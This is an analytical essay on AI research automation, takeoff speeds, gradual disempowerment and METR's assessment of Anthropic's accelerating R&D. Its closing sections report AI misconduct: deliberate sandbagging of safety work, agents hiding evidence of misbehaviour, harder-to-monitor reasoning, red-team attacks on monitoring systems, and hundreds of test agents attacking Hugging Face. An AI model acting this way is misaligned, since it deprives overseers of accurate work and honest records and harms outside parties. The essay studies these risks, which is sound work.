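In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that self-improvement is much less likely than people assume. An AI system would have good reason to avoid it, because an improved system would threaten the original just as a system smarter than people threatens them. Salib thinks catastrophe is much less likely without self-improvement. People might still build dangerous superintelligence with no help from AI, Salib agrees, but in most accounts the chance of self-improvement contributes substantially to the danger.

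Salib's argument is an unusual reason to doubt research automation, since the AI could do the work but wouldn't want to. It applies only to systems that care about their own survival or goals and can refuse. A system without these concerns might build its successor because its developers told it to, and a system that knew how to pass on its goals reliably would have less reason to refuse. The argument should therefore lower both estimates, but the risk from AI that people build themselves would remain.

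Some of the risk can also come from people misusing AI. Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all for several dangers. People might use AI to build biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, an autonomous system might deceive its overseers and resist shutdown, or AI might improve AI faster than anyone can contain. Only the last is the feedback loop. The article mentions the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, and that of Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, of more than 10 per cent within a decade. Neither figure is broken down by cause. If 7 points of a 10 per cent estimate came from misuse and from autonomous systems that people had built, someone who no longer expected the feedback loop at all would still put the risk at 7 per cent.

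A hostile group needs a system good enough to help it design a virus, and steady progress could produce one a few years later than a takeoff would. In his introduction to Naam's essay, Noah Smith writes more broadly that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. On this view, automating AI research mostly affects when powerful AI arrives.

### Losing influence a little at a time

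Catastrophe might not require a hostile system or group either. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future through ordinary competition, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to take power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. Firms serve consumers because consumers have money, and consumers have money largely because firms need their work. Governments that depend on taxes from their citizens' work have a similar reason to keep those citizens reasonably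 content.

If AI replaces human labour and judgement, the reasons companies and states have to serve people weaken together. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses to one that doesn't, and a worker who expects AI to take over a skill has less reason to learn it. Companies that profit from the change can spend some of the profit to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has little incentive to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people stay rich but no longer decide what the economy is for, and a severe one, in which AI outbids them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. They consider even the mild outcome an enormous loss of human potential, and think the process could end in extinction.

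Speed matters little to this mechanism. If labour's share of output fell from 60 to 10 per cent, the decline would take 25 years at 2 percentage points a year and 10 years at 5 points a year. Either way, workers would have lost most of their bargaining power by the end. The slower decline would help only if people used the extra fifteen years to create another source of influence, such as broad ownership of AI companies or a guaranteed income that politicians couldn't easily withdraw. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who benefit from the change to resist such measures, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes wouldn't be enough, because the owners would still face the same competition.

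Their weakest premise may be that nothing else would protect people once employers stopped needing them. Pensioners don't work, and in many countries they have considerable political power. But they live in states that still depend on other people's work, so their case doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

Other accounts of gradual loss end in a sudden event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes many smaller disruptions that wear down a society's resilience until some crisis becomes a catastrophe. If this is right, a slower pace would help more, because societies could recover between disruptions.

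All of these scenarios need AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two of them, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such accounts share. Someone who doubts that AI research will be automated, but expects companies to keep improving AI steadily with human researchers, has little reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment. Someone who doubts it because they think current methods will soon stop producing improvements does have a reason to worry less, because AI might never become good enough to replace most workers.

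The phrase "loss of control" can hide these differences. Lifland said after METR's report that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz reports that roon found such statements confusing because some people use them as a euphemism for extinction and others mean something like gradual disempowerment. Two people could give the same probability of losing control but disagree about whether research automation contributes much to that risk.

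### Late but sudden

People argued about the speed of AI takeoff long before short timelines were common. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated it with Yudkowsky, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Hanson expected an AI revolution spread over decades, like the industrial one. Yudkowsky thought AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in somewhere between a few hours and a few years. Either of them could have been right whether takeoff began in 2030 or 2130.

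Someone can therefore have a long timeline and a high catastrophe estimate because they expect the dangerous period to be short. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a sharp, localized takeoff, in which a much more powerful kind of AI appears suddenly in a completely unprepared world. This AI would differ from today's language models and need far less computing power. If nobody has invented it yet, it could be far off, and progress in language models would give little information about when it will arrive. Whoever invented it would already have more than enough chips to run it.

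Automating AI research later could make the takeoff steeper. If the supply of chips doubled every two years for twenty years, it would grow about a thousandfold, and a company with OpenAI's present share could start with about 20 billion automated researchers instead of 20 million. They would probably get in one another's way, for the reasons Trammell gives, but research could still speed up much more on the first day than it would now.

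The extra decades would allow time to prepare, but people couldn't test safeguards on the new kind of system, and politicians might reasonably have turned to other things. When the takeoff came, progress could run 2 to 20 times as fast, according to research that Transformer cites, which is based on interviews with AI researchers. People would then have less time to deal with job losses, misuse by a dictator, misalignment and every other danger from AI, all at once.

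The main objection to a sudden takeoff comes from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, who took over Hanson's side of the argument. He argues that if someone can build an impressive machine today, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse one a year earlier that was still useful. He therefore predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within some four-year period before it doubled within a single year. That would mean several years of growth at about 19 per cent a year, which would be obvious. Even so, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

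The evidence so far favours the view that useful precursors will come before full automation. AI already does a good deal of the work at Anthropic, though far from all of it. Someone who still expects a late, sudden takeoff has to argue either that this progress will stall or that it will turn out to have little to do with the kind of AI that eventually matters. *Foom & Doom 1* makes the second argument, which is hard to refute with today's measurements.

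However, precursors don't necessarily make the outcome late or safe. According to Mowshowitz, by November 2026 Christiano was saying that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and was calling for a pause. A person can expect each system to be only a little better than the last and still expect new systems to arrive too quickly for anyone to cope.

People who hold the late-but-sudden view may expect a steep takeoff because they think AI will take over AI research. If they come to doubt that, they lose their reason to expect a steep takeoff, and their estimate of catastrophe falls a great deal, while their date in the 2040s hardly changes. If they instead expect a sudden takeoff because people will invent a new and far more efficient kind of AI, doubting automation doesn't change either estimate much.

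### Whether an earlier start could be safer

If chips would accumulate during a delay, advanced AI might be less dangerous if it arrived sooner. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) presents this argument along with several objections. It defines a hardware overhang as an abundance of cheap, powerful hardware on which somebody could suddenly run advanced AI.

At first, only one or two rich companies or governments would be able to afford to build superintelligence, but more could as hardware got cheaper. If the chips for the first such system cost $10 billion and prices halved every two years, the same chips would cost about $310 million ten years later. More competitors would probably mean a more reckless race, and the poorer ones might have no safety staff. Dozens of small laboratories would also be harder for inspectors to watch than a few huge ones. In the worst case,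 anyone could build superintelligence on a personal computer.

A related argument is that a superintelligence doing what people wanted might protect them from engineered pandemics and other future dangers, so they might prefer to face AI first. The 2022 paper takes its figures from Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the risk from AI this century at about 10 per cent. Ord's estimates for other dangerous new technologies add up to about 8 per cent.

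The paper's own numbers still favour waiting. By its guess, superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers add only about 0.003 points a year, roughly 300 times less. The 8 per cent from new technologies, spread evenly over a century, adds about 0.08 points a year, still far below one. Building superintelligence early would reduce the overall risk only if those dangers were concentrated in the next few years, or if alignment research achieved less than a tenth of what the paper assumes.

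The one-point figure is a guess, and someone who thinks researchers learn most from nearly dangerous systems would value early years of waiting much less. The paper still concludes that spending heavily on chips to keep the field small could easily increase the total risk, because it would also make superintelligence arrive sooner. It suggests slowing hardware progress instead, which would limit the number of competitors without shortening the time for alignment research.

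Few competitors now have enough chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to use about eight times as much effective computing power for its automated research "intern" as DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had in total. DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000, and that he expected the shortage to last at least three years. On this evidence, a takeoff in 2027 would involve fewer companies than one in 2035.

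But the same shortage can support the opposite policy. Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China and use that lead to go more slowly, to allow more time to manage the risks.

Software improvements also weaken the advantage of starting early. In his February essay, Ball reports Amodei's estimate that a company's own researchers make its computing power go about four times as far each year. If that means reaching the same capability with a quarter of the chips, a system that costs 10 billion dollars to train would cost about 10 million five years later, even if chips never got cheaper. Automated research would presumably cut the cost faster. The field would then stay small only if the leader used its system to stop everyone else, a possibility considered in the 2022 paper. That would give one company or government the unchecked power that other people fear.

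If someone who accepts the argument for an early start came to doubt that AI research will be automated, their timeline would lengthen, but their estimate of catastrophe could rise. They would expect more chips to have accumulated by the later date, and more competitors to be able to take part.

### How each view responds to doubt about automation

The table shows which way each position's timeline and risk estimates should move if its holder comes to think automated AI research is less likely. It gives only the direction of each change because few of these writers put numbers on both estimates.

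| Position | Date of very capable AI | Catastrophe estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and dangerous because of the loop | Later | Falls, perhaps a great deal | Both estimates rest on the same belief |
| Soon but manageable (Ball) | Somewhat later | Falls slightly from a low level | Strong recursion, the main danger, becomes less likely |
| Misaligned AI without an explosion (*Contra Collier on IABIED*) | Later | Falls slightly | Practice on weaker systems helps, but not enough |
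| Misuse | Later | Changes little | Steady progress also gives attackers what they need |
| Gradual loss of influence (Kulveit and colleagues) | Later | Changes little, unless AI stops improving | Competition replaces people at any pace |
| Late but sudden, through automated research | Changes little | Falls a great deal | The steep part of the takeoff disappears |
| Late but sudden, through a new kind of AI (*Foom & Doom 1*) | Changes little | Changes little | People could invent it without automated research |
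| Safer if early | Later | Could rise | More chips and more competitors by the time it starts |

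## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI isn't speeding up AI research yet, forecasts that rely on the feedback loop rest mostly on theory. If it is, people who doubt research automation have to explain why the help will stop growing. Until this autumn, nearly all the evidence came from AI companies. The most detailed outside evidence is now METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November.

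### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff saw test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, staff numbers, internal surveys and the company's spending on running AI agents. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. According to METR's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases.

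METR tried to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration. Its evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than its evidence about AI's contribution, and its evidence about further acceleration is weaker still.

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project came to accept the conclusion, though they disagreed among themselves. They had reason to expect the opposite, because improvements usually get harder to find and past progress depended heavily on growing computing power.

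### The benchmark estimate

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The technical summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, which estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. This method can score a model that hasn't taken every test, whereas a simple average wouldn't work because no two models have taken all the same tests. Passing a test that most models fail raises a score more than passing an easy one. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them the company's own.

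To detect acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores from an earlier period and another to those from a later period, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. Splitting the data at October 2025, METR gets a ratio of 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic's progress was nearly twice as fast after that date as before. The interval covers only statistical error in this one method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

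The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. For example, if the index showed Anthropic gaining 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year since, the ratio would be 1.9, but a true earlier gain of 13 points a year would lower it to about 1.5. The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the combined trend would be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. METR doesn't know which is right, so both 1.4 and 1.9 are worth taking seriously.

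The estimate also relies on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Lack of access to them may be why Naam saw no sign of faster progress in September.

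Anthropic had already published similar estimates in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The three estimates (1.5, 1.7 and 1.9) probably share much of their data, so they are closer to one finding with updates than to three independent ones. They also don't establish a steady rise, because the 1.5 is only a minimum.

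A benchmark score can also rise faster than a model's usefulness. The journalists Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, leaving out messier work. METR's *Notes* report a finding from earlier in the year that about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, wasn't good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

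METR also lists reasons it might be underestimating the speed-up. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### Separating AI's help from other causes

Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public version of the index grew 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A new training method may therefore have nearly doubled the pace by itself. Epoch AI adds in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen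 the same gain.

METR therefore had to consider what else could have doubled Anthropic's pace. It is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Companies use more training compute every year, and the old pace already reflected that steady growth, so compute could explain the doubling only if its growth had sped up. METR could check this in many areas because it had Anthropic's figures for training compute.

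This weakens the argument that Anthropic's spending on chips explains the speed-up, but doesn't refute it. Anthropic also uses chips for experiments, and METR is confident only in its finding about training. If researchers could suddenly run many more experiments, progress might quicken without help from AI.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025, which implies that AI's share has grown since. If AI caused 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, the figure Lifland and colleagues used to revise their forecasts. A 50 per cent share would give about 1.45. METR calls its guess very uncertain, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for the guess.

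### Why a twelvefold gain can mean a twofold one

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double what employees had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

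METR has particular reason to distrust such estimates because of its own 2025 trial, which Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes. Sixteen experienced software developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. The trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps now, because the tools were much weaker than today's, but it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them.

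In May, METR (2026) also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, overly coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the company's conclusion that the model posed very low risk, but thought the survey did little to support it.

Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, a company could be moving only twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why by working backwards from a doubled pace.

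Cotra first distinguishes software progress from overall AI progress. AI improves partly because companies train with more computing power and partly because researchers find software improvements that make this power go further. Suppose progress used to be four units a year, two from each source. For progress to reach eight units while computing power still contributes two, software must contribute six, three times as many as before. If software used to contribute two-thirds of progress instead of half, it would need to advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

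Faster software progress then requires an even larger increase in labour, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are equally important and that one can partly replace the other. This is the borderline case, with an elasticity of 1, in which a hundred times the labour gives ten times the research effort. Doubling or tripling software progress would therefore take four to nine times the labour.

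Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs more labour every month to keep up its new pace. Cotra thinks the gain needed after several months of faster progress might be about tenfold, though she is very uncertain about this.

By the same calculation, if every researcher became 12 times as productive, software would advance about 3.5 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 12. With software and computing power contributing equally at the start, overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast, and somewhat less than that once the easy ideas had run out.

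Cotra points out that a tenfold gain is more like giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day than giving each a team of ten. A team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

The match between the two figures does not confirm either of them, because it depends on Cotra's assumption about experiments. If the elasticity were 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double the speed of software progress. Overall progress would be at most 1.5 times as fast if software and computing power had contributed equally, and about 1.7 times as fast if software had supplied two-thirds. AI's share of METR's estimate, about 1.7, would be at or above these limits. METR's estimate is therefore some reason to doubt that a shortage of chips for experiments limits research as tightly as Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic calculation implies. If that calculation is right, something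 besides research labour probably sped up Anthropic's progress.

### The companies' own indicators

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its research work in August measures who does the work, not how fast the company advances. If that work used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and Claude now does it instantly, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI's help with the work that people still lead. This agrees with Anthropic staff, who told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

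Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates the recent rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research work. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. But Claude may have taken on the easiest quarter of the work first, and the extrapolation could fail if the rest is harder to hand over.

Anthropic's figures on code have a similar weakness. The company reported in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. As an illustration,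 if a researcher's output rises with the cube root of the amount of code when nothing else changes, eight times the code would double the output.

OpenAI's figures on tokens and experiments, which Naam uses, are less encouraging. The company still aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress, but a sceptic can reasonably give a goal little weight as evidence of what AI can do now.

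In the experiment on unpublished papers that Salvaggio cites, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents a harder test than most benchmarks do. The people who wrote the original papers rejected the agents' versions. The test covered only two papers, the judges may have preferred their own approach, and Anthropic's newest internal models may do better. Still, it tested the judgement to recognise a failing idea and try another, which an index of well-specified tasks mostly leaves out.

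Its result doesn't contradict METR's, because an assistant can make a good researcher twice as fast without being able to replace that researcher. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, similarly writes that METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

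### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI could speed up AI research without causing self-sustaining acceleration, for example if the pace of research doubled and then stayed there. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues model how AI speeds up AI research and ask whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration. When the paper came out in July, they judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough.

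Naam's argument rests on the same condition, that each advance must bring about another at least as large. If each advance brings about another x times as large, all the rounds together multiply the pace by 1/(1 − x). METR's figures can be put into this formula if we assume that AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration in each case.

| Total acceleration | AI's part alone | x (self-sustaining at 1) |
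|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low figure that wouldn't surprise METR) | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.32 | 0.24 |
| 1.9 (main benchmark estimate) | 1.72 | 0.42 |
| 3 (high figure that wouldn't surprise METR) | 2.6 | 0.62 |

The lowest row roughly matches Naam's view that the loop is at least five times too weak. The loop is stronger in the main estimate, but it would still have to become about 2.4 times as strong to sustain itself. Even the highest row is below 1, so METR's estimate and the finding by Cunningham and colleagues can both be right.

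The calculation is rough because it treats x as fixed, when x has probably risen over the past year as AI took on more of the work. It also assumes that recent improvements have already had their full effect. If Anthropic's newest models have only begun to speed up its research, x is higher than the value in the table. The important question for a sceptic is whether x will keep rising or level off below 1.

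METR looked for evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, and found none. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so METR isn't confident in this finding.

Some bottlenecks would also be almost impossible to detect at today's pace. Suppose AI will never speed up a tenth of the work, which limits any speed-up to tenfold. To double the overall pace, AI would have to make the other nine-tenths 2.25 times as fast. Without that limit, it would have to make all of the work twice as fast. Nobody could reliably use a company's records today to tell these two cases apart, though they would lead to very different futures.

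### Redactions and Anthropic's interests

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it, which they do. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Seeing all the evidence wouldn't settle the matter either, because METR and Anthropic researchers were themselves very unsure how to fit it together.

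McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them, saying that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

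Anthropic has a financial interest in how people see its progress. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Investors might pay more for a company whose research is accelerating. But Anthropic also has reasons to play down the speed-up, because a speed-up could lead to stricter regulation and to obligations under its own safety policy.

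There is some evidence that Anthropic's public statements understated how much AI is speeding up its research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

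METR's ties to AI companies are a reason to want a second group to examine the same data. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. It also needs companies' permission to do this kind of work again. Neither tie shows that METR slanted its conclusions, and it has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports twice this year. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". That analysis wouldn't be an independent check, but it could help outsiders if it included some of the evidence that METR had to leave out.

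### Results that would change a sceptic's mind

Sceptics who doubt that AI can do all of AI research need different evidence from those who doubt that the gains will compound. For each kind of evidence, the table gives a result that one of these groups would find hard to dismiss.

| Evidence | Result that would be hard to dismiss | Doubt it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark index | A similar speed-up on messy projects that people judge, with models that outsiders can test | That AI has sped up research much at all |
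| METR's 80 per cent share | Teams that get a new model early pull ahead of similar teams that get it months later | That AI caused the speed-up |
| Staff reports | A randomised trial with current models finds large gains in measured time | That AI makes researchers much more productive |
| Share of research that Claude leads | Claude chooses the ideas behind major improvements as often as people do | That AI can replace human judgement |
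| Agents' research papers | Reviewers who don't know the author accept agents' papers as often as people's | That AI can do research by itself |
| Search for bottlenecks | Progress keeps accelerating while staff numbers and chips stay about the same | That the gains will compound |

A company is unlikely to run the last test deliberately, because it would have to stop buying chips. METR could run an easier but weaker test by repeating its assessment with the same index and baseline. If Anthropic were still moving at about 1.9 times its old pace in October 2027, despite much better models, AI's help would have kept up with the growing difficulty of research but not overtaken it. If the ratio had risen to 4, sceptics would have to attribute the increase to growth in staff and chips, or find a new explanation for why the loop isn't compounding. The assessment would again have to use unreleased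 models, since the public ones can lag by months.

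## Can oversight and safety research keep up?

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the company can also use it to make AI safer. Automated research might then reduce the dangers it creates. Someone who came to doubt that AI research will be automated should therefore expect slower growth in both the dangers and the safety work. How far their estimate of the risk of catastrophe should fall depends on which of the two they had expected to grow faster.

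### Safety problems that AI can work on now

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten target failures, which are known faults in how a model behaves. The study also involved 28 human researchers, but Chen and colleagues don't call it a direct comparison. A direct comparison would require giving people and agents the same time, computing power and information.

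The main limitation, stated in the title, is that the failures are well characterised, meaning that somebody has already described them and can measure them. If a model agrees with its users too readily, for example, developers can write a thousand questions in which the user states something false, count how often the model agrees, and let agents try changes to the training until the count falls. Agents can't do this for the untested failures that Chen and colleagues warn about.

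Wen and colleagues had built an automated researcher in April 2026 for a different problem, weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. This stands in for people training systems smarter than themselves. Researchers usually measure how much of its full ability the stronger model shows after this training. For example, the weaker model might get 60 per cent of the answers right, and the stronger one 90 per cent when trained on correct answers. If the stronger model gets 75 per cent when trained only by the weaker one, the method has recovered half of the gap.

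An agent can calculate this score after every attempt, which makes the problem well suited to automation. But the score exists only because researchers already have the correct answers. When people train a system on questions they can't answer, they have no 90 per cent figure to compare it with. They would have to trust that a method that worked on the practice problems also works on the real one.

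### Why easily measured work comes first

AI tends to take over research first where it gets quick and clear feedback. Lermen argues from this that automation will help capabilities research more than safety research, but the same difference exists within safety research. Tests for dangerous abilities involve a lot of engineering and give results that researchers can count. The same is true of AI control, the search for ways to stop a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Alignment theory depends much more on insight, and it is hard to tell whether a theorist is making progress. If AI speeds up testing and control work first, companies could soon have many more safety tests but little more understanding of what a good score on them means.

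Safety research also has the advantage of needing less computing power, so a shortage of chips would hold it back less than capabilities research. Suppose that capabilities research depends equally on labour and chips, while safety research depends four-fifths on labour and one-fifth on chips. With a hundred times the labour and the same chips, capabilities research would go 10 times as fast (100^0.5) and safety research about 40 times as fast (100^0.8). But if a quarter of safety work consists of judging what to test and whether to believe the result, and AI can't speed up that quarter, safety research can never go more than four times as fast as it does now. Capabilities research needs judgement too, but researchers there can usually spot a bad idea by its low score.

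Mediocre AI output can be useful for some safety work. To test a monitor, researchers need many examples of an agent trying to hide a flaw in a piece of code, and clumsy examples still help. A thousand mediocre ideas for training a model are much less useful. Capabilities research may also become slower to check as AI improves. Once models can do most tasks that take a week, finding out whether the next model is better could take weeks, unless somebody finds a quicker substitute for the test. Many safety experiments are short, but nobody can run the one that would settle the most important question, which is how a system behaves once it has enough power to take over.

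People can influence whether safety research is automated before capabilities research. They can turn vague safety problems into measurable ones, for instance by training a model to have a hidden fault and checking which methods find it. They can also let safety researchers use each new model before capabilities researchers do.

None of this helps if the automated researchers deliberately withhold effort. A misaligned system might do excellent work on capabilities but do every safety project, say, 10 per cent worse than it could. No single transcript would look like sabotage, because human researchers have off days too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls this danger diffuse sandbagging. Anthropic argues there that it would probably limit the harm if the misalignment was of a known kind or appeared only in some situations. It is less confident about a model that is misaligned in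 all situations without anyone knowing, and relies mostly on the argument that such a model is very unlikely.

### Can people still see what AI systems do?

Monitors that read a model's chain of thought are one of the main ways to catch a system that is holding back or hiding something. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September, is harder to monitor. This makes a clean record less reassuring, though it doesn't mean that Astra is hiding anything. If a monitor catches nine in ten bad transcripts, 90 alerts imply about 100 bad transcripts, but if it catches only half, they imply about 180. The company has to test the monitor to know what share it catches.

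METR's *Updates* (2026) describe two such tests. In March, a METR employee reported spending three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research reported doing the same to OpenAI's for three weeks. Both tests found several vulnerabilities the companies hadn't known about. The testers were experts with inside access, so an ordinary agent might not have found them, and the companies can now fix them. But if one or two people could find several in three weeks, there are probably more. METR has also warned that AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as their other security systems.

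The most serious failure of oversight so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated the attack in August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked. A week after the attack ended, and four days after Hugging Face made it public, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

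The attack shows that hundreds of agents can act together against their developers' wishes, and that a leading company can take days to find out. This makes it harder to rely on copies of a misaligned system to expose one another. The attack is much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to shape their successors, because the agents' aims seem to have been limited to the test they were taking.

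Such agents could still be dangerous in a laboratory that had automated its research. A new model has to pass safety checks before the company will use it. If the agent building the model looked for ways around those checks just to finish its task, an unsafe model could get through, even if no system had any plan for its successor.

Some failures of oversight are more ordinary and don't require an AI system to deceive anyone. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account, notes that Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company revised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. If people can overlook a fault in their own safeguards for that long, faster research gives them more chances to do it.

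### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Anthropic now publishes reports that estimate how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews parts of them. These reviews are the best available test of whether outside checks can keep up with a fast-moving company.

METR accepted the February report's conclusion on automated research only because of later evidence. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. By its review in May, METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in an important field. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. Some of the evidence that the report should have provided therefore emerged only in the months after it, and a company that moves faster leaves less time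 for such evidence to emerge.

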